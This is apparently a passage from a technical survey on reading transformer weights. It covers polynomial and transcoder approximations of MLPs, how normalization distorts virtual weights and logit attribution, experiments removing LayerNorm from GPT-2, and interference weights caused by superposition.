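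Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that their method excludes most leading architectures because these have non-polynomial functions between their components. A standard transformer with bilinear MLPs still has normalization and ordinary attention patterns, which both depend on the input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, which writes an entire standard transformer as a single tensor. That tensor changes with the input, so it describes the model's computation on only one text at a time.

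### Approximating a trained MLP with a polynomial

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) leave the trained network unchanged and calculate the polynomial that approximates its output with the smallest average squared error. This average depends on which inputs occur, so they assume the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. They use a Gaussian because it adds the least information beyond those two quantities.

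When a network's inputs are Gaussian, the input to each neuron's activation function follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance can be calculated from the weights. For ReLU and GELU, exact formulas then give the averages needed to find the polynomial that best fits the activation function. The method also works for gated layers.

To get the best linear approximation of a ReLU layer, we take the last section's formula, W_out D(x) W_in x, replace each 1 or 0 in D(x) with the probability that the neuron is on, and add a constant. The weights then combine into one matrix that is the same for every input. A quadratic approximation also has a coefficient for each pair of inputs, and we can analyse these coefficients with eigenvectors, as in a bilinear layer.

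Take a single ReLU neuron whose reading z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is on half the time, so the best line has slope ½. The best line is about 0.40 + 0.5z, and the best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.5z + 0.20z². The line explains 73% of the variance in the neuron's output and the quadratic explains 97%, but neither is reliable far from the assumed inputs:

| Reading z | ReLU | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
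|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 25.1 |

The coefficients also depend on the assumed distribution of readings. If the mean reading is 2 instead of 0, the neuron is on about 98% of the time, and the slope of the best line rises from 0.5 to 0.98, even though the neuron's weights are the same.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, even at the end of training. Linear approximations became much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg infer that the network was learning to use relationships between pairs of pixels during this period.

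The linear approximation still captured much of what the network relied on. It uses ten of the 784 input directions. When Belrose and Rigg removed those ten from every image, people could still recognise the digits, but the original network did no better than chance. Removing four directions cut its accuracy below 50%.

MNIST suits this method unusually well, because people struggle to tell its images from ones sampled from a mixture of Gaussians. Language models probably suit it less well. Rarely active features don't follow a bell curve, and a few strong gate readings can account for much of a gated layer's activity, as the last section showed. A polynomial fitted to typical inputs is least accurate at these extreme values. Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work.

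Input size also limits the method. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 pairs of pixels, counting each pixel paired with itself. This was already too many to solve for the coefficients exactly with a realistic input distribution, so Belrose and Rigg started with coefficients calculated for simple Gaussian noise and adjusted them by training on samples. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, like OLMo-7B's, would need about 8.4 million pair coefficients for every output. Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the highest that is practical, so the method can't handle a layer that a quadratic fits badly.

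### Transcoders

A transcoder makes no assumption about the shape of the input distribution, because it learns from the model's real activations. Its encoder matrix computes a number for each feature from the residual stream. A threshold sets numbers below a learned cut-off to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A decoder matrix then multiplies each remaining number by its feature's output vector and adds up the results. Training reduces both the difference between this sum and the real MLP's output and a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

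Suppose one feature reads with (1, −1), has a threshold of 1 and writes (2, 0). A feature in a later layer reads with (1, 1). The virtual weight between them is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 for every input. If the stream holds (3, 1), the first feature's reading is 2, which is above the threshold, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the later feature's reading. If the stream holds (1.5, 1), the first feature's reading is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so it adds nothing.

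A transcoder has the same kind of on/off switch as a ReLU layer, so we still have to run the model to know which features are on. But it is easier to read, because few features are on at once and people can usually say what they stand for.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in language models in 2024. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate output vector for that layer's MLP and for each later one. The reconstructed output of an MLP is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it. The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the second feature's reading vector with the sum of the output vectors that the first feature writes before the second one reads.

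Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. When a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these seven into features in the first layer.

Some of the resulting virtual weights are easy to read. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features that predict a number ending in 5. Most are much harder to interpret, partly because many large weights connect features that are never active together.

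The reconstructions are far from exact:

| Model | Features in transcoder | Active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstructions, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. Results for image models are similar. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders that explained about 85% to 95% of the variance in MLP outputs.

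Training a transcoder also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They estimate about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

To explain a model's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each reconstruction back in as a constant and hold the attention patterns and normalization at their values on that prompt. The substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly, but only for that prompt, and the added constants have no explanation. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, these constants made up nearly everything on the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

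Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the explanation shows that the model's prediction of "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not how the model found that mention, which is the main thing an induction head does.

### Whether a substitute works the same way

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could be computing something different from the MLP it replaces. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 5), and x never exceeds 5 in the training text. A single feature that computes ReLU(x) will match the layer on all of that text, but at x = 10 the layer gives 5 and the feature gives 10. Reading the weights is supposed to explain what a network does on such untested inputs, so this objection applies to any explanation that relies on a trained substitute.

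Cross-layer transcoders have an additional problem, because they skip steps. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version cannot show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does work that way, the cross-layer version's shorter explanation is unfaithful.

Their main defence is to change features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the explanation's predictions. For the sum 36 + 59, the explanation had one pathway for the answer's last digit and another for its approximate size. When they suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the final 6, its answer changed from 95 to 98. The last digit was wrong but the size was about right, as the explanation predicted.

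They also removed features one at a time across 20 prompts. The influence that the explanations assigned to a feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on later features. This is good evidence that the explanations identify many of the connections that matter, but the tests are weaker than they seem. The experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct connection between two features, because it adds the first feature's output vector to the stream that the second feature reads from. Only the indirect effects test the explanation. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they usually reported results from the layer where the intervention worked best.

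A stricter test made the same change to the substitute and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew over further layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, were slightly less faithful on this test, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a substitute uses the same mechanism as the original. The effects differed far more in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the substitute does not recalculate normalization when the stream changes.

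## How normalization layers tie every component to every other

Bilinear layers and transcoders deal with the nonlinear functions inside an MLP, but they leave normalization in place. Normalization stabilizes training by keeping activations at a manageable size. But because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, one component can change another's input even when the virtual weight between them is zero.

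### Which parts fold away

LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, takes a vector x with d coordinates and computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ is their standard deviation, √((1/d) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and γ and β are a scale and a bias that the model learns. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square instead:

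RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, where r = √((1/d) Σxᵢ² + ε)

RMSNorm takes slightly less computation than LayerNorm. It has largely replaced LayerNorm in current language models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Both normalize each position in the text separately. A model normally has one normalization step before each layer's attention heads, one before each MLP and one before the unembedding, so the 12-layer GPT-2 Small has 25.

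Most of LayerNorm is linear. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix. In two dimensions, its rows are (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which turn (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5). Scaling by γ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, and β adds a constant. The component that reads the result first multiplies it by its own matrix, so we can merge, or "fold", all three steps into that component's weights without changing what the model does.

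Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that, after folding, both versions reduce to division by a measure of the stream's size. No fixed matrix can do this, because the divisor is different for every vector.

### How a component acts through the divisor

Suppose the stream holds (3, 4), and a later component reads only the first coordinate after RMSNorm (with a scale of 1 and ε left out). The divisor is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.54, so the component reads 3/3.54, or about 0.85. Now let another component write to the second coordinate only. Its virtual weight to the reader is zero, but the reading can still change:

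| The other component writes | Stream | Divisor | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 4) | 3.54 | 0.85 |
| (0, 8) | (3, 12) | 8.75 | 0.34 |
| (0, −4) | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| (0, −8) | (3, −4) | 3.54 | 0.85 |

Writing to the second coordinate can lower the reading, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the stream already contained. The same is true for any component that writes to the stream and any later one that reads from it at that position.

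RMSNorm's effect is limited because it divides all readings at a position by the same positive number. This never changes the sign of a folded reading, so a ReLU neuron with no bias would switch on for exactly the same inputs with or without RMSNorm. However, attention patterns and gated neurons also respond to the size of their readings.

Most single components also change the divisor very little. If a component's output is a tenth as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the divisor rises by about 0.5%.

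### Freezing the divisor

Researchers usually get around normalization by running the model on a text, recording the divisor at each position and treating it as a constant. In the example, the reader's output becomes the first coordinate divided by 3.54, which is linear and gives the correct 0.85.

Freezing the divisor lets us add up what each component contributed on that text, but not predict what would happen if something changed. With the divisor frozen at 3.54, writing (0, 8) seems to have no effect, although the true reading falls to 0.34.

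Finding the constant also requires running the model, so the connection again depends on the input. The weights alone determine the connection only up to an unknown positive factor, which is the variable scaling that Elhage and colleagues set aside.

Using a single constant for all inputs would avoid this problem, but the trained network needs its divisors to vary. When Heimersheim replaced all the divisors in GPT-2 Small with averages at once, the model broke and could not recover. Its loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, while a model that gave all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. This happened even though, as Heimersheim notes, σ doesn't vary much from text to text, except at the first position and at the tokens that mark the end of a text.

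### The error in direct logit attribution

Freezing matters most in direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating how much an attention head or other component raised the score of a particular next token. Let r be the stream just before the final normalization, c the part that the component wrote, and u the token's reading vector in the unembedding matrix. After folding, the method computes

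c · u / σ(r)

where σ(r) is the recorded divisor. The component's true direct effect is the change in the logit when we subtract c from the stream and normalize again:

r · u / σ(r) − (r − c) · u / σ(r − c)

The attribution equals the true effect only if removing c leaves the divisor unchanged. In the example, with r = (3, 12), c = (0, 8) and u = (1, 0), the attribution is 0 but the true effect is 0.34 − 0.85 = −0.51.

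Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text passages, using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the attribution differed from the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's average size (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

An error that large is surprising if single heads barely change the divisor. One likely reason is that the divisor scales the whole logit, while a head supplies only a small part of it. Suppose the logit is 20, and one head supplies 0.2 of it and adds 0.5% to the divisor. Removing the head takes away the 0.2 but also shrinks the divisor, which raises the remaining 19.8 by about 0.1. The logit therefore falls by only about 0.1, half of what the attribution gives.

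Some of the 49% error may not affect the model's predictions. Baroni and colleagues compared raw logits, so the error could include a constant added to every logit, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the divisor can't be constant in the network as trained, further training might make that possible. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 Small by freezing one normalization step at a time and training the model further after each. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one data-centre chip. The model's loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850 respectively.

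Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That would matter a lot in a commercial product, but much less in a model meant for study.

Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each LayerNorm with

γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ_avg + β

where σ_avg is a constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the model at the moment of replacement. They started with the steps before the MLPs, one layer at a time. Then they replaced those before attention, treating the input to the attention scores separately from the input to the values that heads copy. The step before the unembedding came last. The loss usually jumped after a replacement and then recovered.

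Larger models needed another change. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation at each position just before the unembedding, σ̂ is its average over ordinary positions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encouraged the model to keep its residual stream at a similar size at every position, so that one constant could suit them all. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

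The table shows how much higher the loss was in models without LayerNorm than in copies that kept it and had the same number of extra training steps. Losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms. The filtered Pile leaves out passages containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Training steps | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile | Full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | +0.067 | +0.065 | +0.034 |
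| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | +0.025 | +0.063 | +0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | +0.014 | +0.009 | +0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | +0.025 | +0.017 | about +128 |

The gaps on the filtered Pile are larger when measured against the original models, which had no extra training, at 0.086, 0.096, 0.081 and 0.025. Extra training on OpenWebText made even the copies with LayerNorm slightly worse on the Pile, so some of that difference comes from the training rather than from removing normalization. Training for longer didn't close the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm.

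The enormous figure for GPT-2 XL comes from very few passages. Its median loss on the full Pile was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. In one failing passage, a software licence followed by C++ code, the loss on individual tokens exceeded 1.7 million.

LayerNorm gives every vector the same size before scaling, so the logits can't exceed a fixed limit. If a constant divisor replaces it, a residual stream a thousand times too large produces logits about a thousand times too large, and the model can be extremely confident in a wrong prediction. A small average loss on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that such a model will behave well on unusual inputs.

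### What removal does for interpretability

Making every divisor constant reduced the error in direct logit attribution from 49% to zero, because σ(r) and σ(r − c) became the same number. The extra training didn't cause the drop, since the error was 58% in the copy that had the same training but kept LayerNorm. The virtual weights between components are also exact for direct effects, but activation functions and attention patterns still prevent them from describing indirect effects exactly.

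Attribution patching gave disappointing results. It is a fast approximation to activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another and records how the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching can estimate many effects from a few runs by multiplying the difference between an activation's values in the two runs by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

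Normalization seemed an obvious cause of errors in gradient-based predictions, because stretching a vector doesn't change the result of dividing it by its root mean square. At (3, 4), the gradient of the normalized vector in the direction of (3, 4) is therefore zero. If we replace (3, 4) with (−3, −4), the gradient predicts no change, but the first normalized coordinate goes from 0.85 to −0.85.

Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to work out which person receives an object. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so if anything the errors grew slightly. They concluded that the remaining nonlinearities, in attention and the MLPs,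 probably cause most of the error.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons have a useful effect through the normalization divisor. Confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, are in the last MLP and have large output vectors that point almost entirely in directions the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. Multiplying out the weights would therefore suggest that these neurons have almost no effect on any token's logit.

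Their effect comes from making the stream larger. In the earlier example, suppose one token's logit is the first normalized coordinate and a second token's logit is its negative. With the stream at (3, 4), the logits are 0.85 and −0.85, and the first token gets a probability of about 85%. Adding (0, 8) to the stream shrinks the logits to 0.34 and −0.34, which lowers the first token's probability to about 67% without changing which token is more likely.

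*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports neurons of this kind in the GPT-2 family and in LLaMA2 7B, a larger and newer model. The more a neuron wrote to the unread directions, the more of its effect passed through normalization. For these neurons, folding the linear parts and reading the rest would miss their main function, not just get its size wrong.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after they removed LayerNorm. In the original model, fixing all three at their average activations lowered the entropy of the predictions (how widely they spread probability across tokens) by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, fixing them changed neither entropy nor loss. The neurons still had the large output vectors that identify them, but those vectors no longer affected the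 model's confidence.

The model also became overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, since the reported 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the error nearly doubled.

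GPT-2 XL changed much less. Its calibration error was 0.025 without LayerNorm and 0.022 with it. Its entropy without LayerNorm was 2.381, slightly above the 2.358 of the copy given the same extra training with LayerNorm. The severity of overconfidence therefore differs between model sizes, at least on ordinary text.

The disabled neurons don't explain everything either. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by about 12% in total, much more than the three neurons produced in the original model. Baroni and colleagues also held the top three neurons fixed in a copy of GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

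### Whether normalization does any work

Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they narrowed the title and claimed only that small transformers can keep comparable performance without it.

The narrower claim is easier to defend because the networks adapted to the removal of LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. LayerNorm's division removes this difference before other components read the vector. After Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the vector's length stayed between about 300 and 500.

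Removing LayerNorm had less effect on "attention sinks", the attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first position. They made up 55% of heads in the original model and 45% in the model without LayerNorm. The second model must have some way of favouring the first position that doesn't depend on the vector's unusual length.

Both interpretations are therefore partly right. A network can learn to work without normalization with a small loss in performance, but the original network uses it, and removing it changes how the network computes its outputs. Heimersheim says that nobody knows whether findings about the altered model would transfer to the original. The same is true of models converted to bilinear layers.

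The final normalization, just before the unembedding, seems to matter more than the others. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give a mathematical reason. Once the correct token has the highest logit, a model can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits. In the two-token example, doubling the logits raises the correct token's probability from 85% to 97% without the model learning anything new about the text. The final normalization prevents this because it divides out any increase in the stream's scale. In their experiments without it, logits grew rapidly during training.

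Kanavalau and colleagues used a different method to remove normalization. They mixed the normalized vector with a fixed rescaling of the same vector, then gradually shifted the mix until only the fixed version remained. They did this in all the chosen layers at once. When they also removed the final normalization step, they added a penalty that kept the stream near one target size, which controlled most of the growth in the logits.

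On GPT-2 XL, their method avoided the earlier severe failure on the full Pile. The loss was 2.53 when they kept only the final normalization and 2.65 when they removed all normalization, compared with 2.47 for the control with LayerNorm. Removing normalization therefore doesn't inevitably cause that failure. On GPT-2 Large, removing all normalization gave a slightly lower loss than the control on OpenWebText and the filtered Pile.

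Keeping only the final normalization step is safer, but it gives up part of what interpretability researchers want. Connections between components inside the model become exact, though direct logit attribution still has its error. Confidence neurons should also keep working, because they act through that final step.

### Newer models and training without normalization

The largest model in any of these experiments is GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. Kanavalau and colleagues also trained models with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, the combination common today, but these had only 1 to 30 million parameters. Removing the internal normalization during training raised their loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing all normalization raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. The models learned from simple children's stories, so the results are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

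Removing LayerNorm could also appeal to developers because it can speed up a model. With the internal steps folded away, the 30-million-parameter model generated text up to 18% faster. Larger models may be harder to convert. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni's group report exploding gradients in GPT-2 Large and XL and say they ran out of time to finish an attempt on the Pythia models. In slides for a 2026 conference, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still listed as open questions what causes this instability and whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

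Removing normalization can also be combined with other changes that make a model easier to analyse. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had piecewise-linear activation functions and a simplified attention function. Replacing all 25 LayerNorms with fixed maps added only 0.0087 to its loss. Somani wanted to use software to prove statements about parts of the model, and a fixed final step reduces some of those proofs to simple arithmetic. Attention was still too hard to handle at that size, so Somani replaced the attention head being studied with a short program.

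Other researchers leave normalization out from the start and put something else in its place. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often trace an S-shaped curve. They replaced it with Dynamic Tanh:

γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1, and α is learned. Transformers with Dynamic Tanh matched or beat those with normalization. Its most prominent successor, Derf, uses another S-shaped curve, erf(αx + s), where s is a learned shift. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Derf outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on tasks including image recognition, speech and DNA modelling.

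Neither substitute is linear. With α = 0.5, raising a coordinate x from 0 to 1 increases tanh(αx) by 0.46, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.06. But both substitutes transform each coordinate separately, so in the earlier example, writing (0, 8) would no longer affect a component that reads only the first coordinate.

But the problem remains for most features, because they are directions spread over many coordinates. Suppose a component applies the reading vector (1, 1) to the output of Dynamic Tanh, again with α = 0.5, a scale of 1 and no bias. When the stream holds (1, 1), the component reads 0.92. If another component adds (4, −4), which is at right angles to the reading vector, the stream becomes (5, −3) and the reading falls to 0.08. As with RMSNorm, one component can have a large effect on another even when the virtual weight between them is zero.

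*SCALAR* (2025), a study of how features interact in small language models, suggests that normalization helps mainly by squashing extreme values, rather than through the exact statistics it computes. If so, the same squashing that helps training also makes the weights hard to read, so it makes sense to train with a nonlinear step and remove it afterwards. Researchers who want exact virtual weights from the start have mostly used tiny models, such as a one-layer transformer trained without normalization.

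## How superposition creates connections that mean nothing

Even an exact virtual weight can be meaningless. If two features overlap only because the network has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate, they still have a nonzero virtual weight between them. Someone reading the weights can easily mistake this interference weight for something the network has learned.

### A pentagon worked by hand

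The pentagon from the 2022 toy models by Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions, is small enough to check every weight. The network computes

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x holds the five feature values, the columns of W are the five feature vectors, and b is a bias. Its task is to return x unchanged. Ideally, WᵀW, the table of virtual weights between features, would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

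If the vectors have length 1, each entry in the table is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| **2** | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| **3** | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| **4** | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
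| **5** | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

Only five of the 25 entries are needed for the task. The features are unrelated, but the other 20 entries make each feature appear to weakly promote two others and strongly suppress the remaining two. The ten suppressing entries are 81% as large in magnitude as the five needed ones.

The network still works most of the time because the bias and the ReLU remove most of the interference. With a bias of −0.309 and active features at strength 1, it gives:

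| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the output is free of interference but too small. Trained networks make up for this by using longer vectors. With a vector length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the output is exactly 1.

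When features 1 and 3 are active, the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which lies between them. Vectors 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times vector 2, so the network holds the same two numbers as if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.618. A better way of reading the two dimensions therefore wouldn't help.

This error is rare in the trained network, where each feature was active on one input in twenty. About 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature, and about 1% have exactly two that are not neighbours.

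No other arrangement would have less interference in total. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give a lower limit for n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The squares of the unwanted entries must add up to at least

n(n − d) / d

For five features in two dimensions, this is 7.5, and the squares of the pentagon's unwanted entries add up to exactly that: 10 × 0.309² + 10 × 0.809² = 7.5.

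### Chance connections in a large model

The same limit gives the typical size of interference in larger networks. The n(n − 1) unwanted entries have an average square of at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)), which is close to 1/d when there are many more features than dimensions. Random directions give an average square of 1/d, so by this measure they are almost as good as the best possible arrangement. A typical interference weight is about 1/√d in both cases.

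In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, like OLMo-7B's, this is the 0.016 mentioned earlier. That seems negligible, but a large model has a great many pairs of features. Suppose a million features write to the stream in random directions and a million later features read from it, which makes a trillion connections. Inner products of random vectors nearly follow a bell curve, and the largest of N of them is roughly

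√(2 ln N / d)

For a trillion connections, this gives 0.116. A more exact calculation gives about 0.11, which is seven times the typical size. With a billion features on each side, the largest connection would still be only about 0.14.

Ignoring every weight below 0.11 would therefore remove nearly all the chance connections, but it would also remove any real connections weaker than that. Suppose a later feature has 20 real inputs, each with a weight of 0.05. About 1,400 of the million earlier features would have chance connections to it at least that strong, so any cutoff low enough to keep the 20 real inputs would also keep those 1,400. If the 20 are active together at strength 1, they add 1.0 to the later feature's reading, far more than any single chance connection could, so a higher cutoff would remove the mechanism we were looking for.

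Chance connections also add up, but more slowly because they partly cancel. A hundred unrelated features, each active at strength 1, would typically shift a reading by about 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks tend to place features that often occur together at right angles, where they don't interfere. Features that never occur together can overlap heavily with little harm. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network on two sets of 100 features that were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. A weight can therefore be large because it almost never affects the network's output.

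### Why finding the right features is not enough

In the pentagon example, 20 of the 25 weights between features are interference, even though we know exactly what the features are. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. If the features on both sides of a connection share dimensions, the weights between them must too.

The trillion connections in the last example come from a million writing vectors and a million reading vectors, which contain about 8 billion numbers in total, so training can't set each connection independently. When training changes a feature's writing vector to strengthen one useful connection, it also changes that feature's connections to most of the other reading vectors.

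Olah and colleagues studied the effect in two toy models. They ask readers to treat the work like early experiments shared at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all of it.

The first model is a larger version of the pentagon network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. They stopped its training early because the result looked more like a real language model. They also trained a second copy from a different random seed and compared the two copies weight by weight. The real weights, from each feature to itself, were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. In fully trained copies, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still didn't agree.

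Comparing seeds may not work as a test for interference outside this model, where all the features were independent. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared image classifiers trained from different seeds. The pattern of overlaps between the classes' reading vectors was similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Some of the overlap reflects real similarity, such as between cats and dogs. But if the structure of the data leads every copy to the same arrangement, every copy will have the same interference, and comparing seeds will make that interference look like a real connection.

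In the first toy model, the real weights were also much larger than the rest. This isn't always true of language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer language model, found a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) whose plausible and implausible connections overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues built their second model to reproduce this overlap. Instead of copying its input, the network had to imitate

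ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a fixed random table of weights and every entry of v is −0.1. They divided 128 features into eight blocks, allowed connections only within a block, and made about 10% of those nonzero. By this count, only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. The network had 16 dimensions, separate matrices for writing and reading, and inputs in which each feature was active 30% of the time.

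The real and interfering weights now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. But the researchers struggled to find settings that produced this overlap, and it did not last when they trained the model to convergence. The experiment shows that the overlap can occur, but not how common it is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later found helpful and harmful weights at every size in a trained one-layer transformer.

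### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. One definition is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, the weight the network would have if features didn't need to share dimensions. In the pentagon, the ideal weight between two different features is 0, so every 0.309 and −0.809 is entirely interference.

The other definition uses the loss. We set only one virtual weight to zero and measure how the loss changes. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

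These definitions can classify the same weight differently. The pentagon with vectors of length 1 and a bias of −0.309 has a weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to feature 2. When both features are active, this weight offsets the bias and raises feature 2's output from 0.691 to the correct value of 1. When features 1 and 3 are active, it helps produce the false output for feature 2. The weight is interference under the ideal-weight definition whatever the data, but under the loss definition that depends on which pair is more common in the data.

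The definitions can also differ on useful weights. If compression shrinks a weight from an ideal 1 to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the ideal-weight definition, even though setting the weight to zero would do harm.

Olah and colleagues point out that expanding a network until every feature has its own dimension, then training it further to remove the interference, would be impractical for a large model and might not reveal the ideal weights anyway. Features are rarely perfectly clean, so some interference weights may slightly lower the loss and remain after the further training. With the extra dimensions, the larger network could also learn connections that the original never had, or put new features into superposition.

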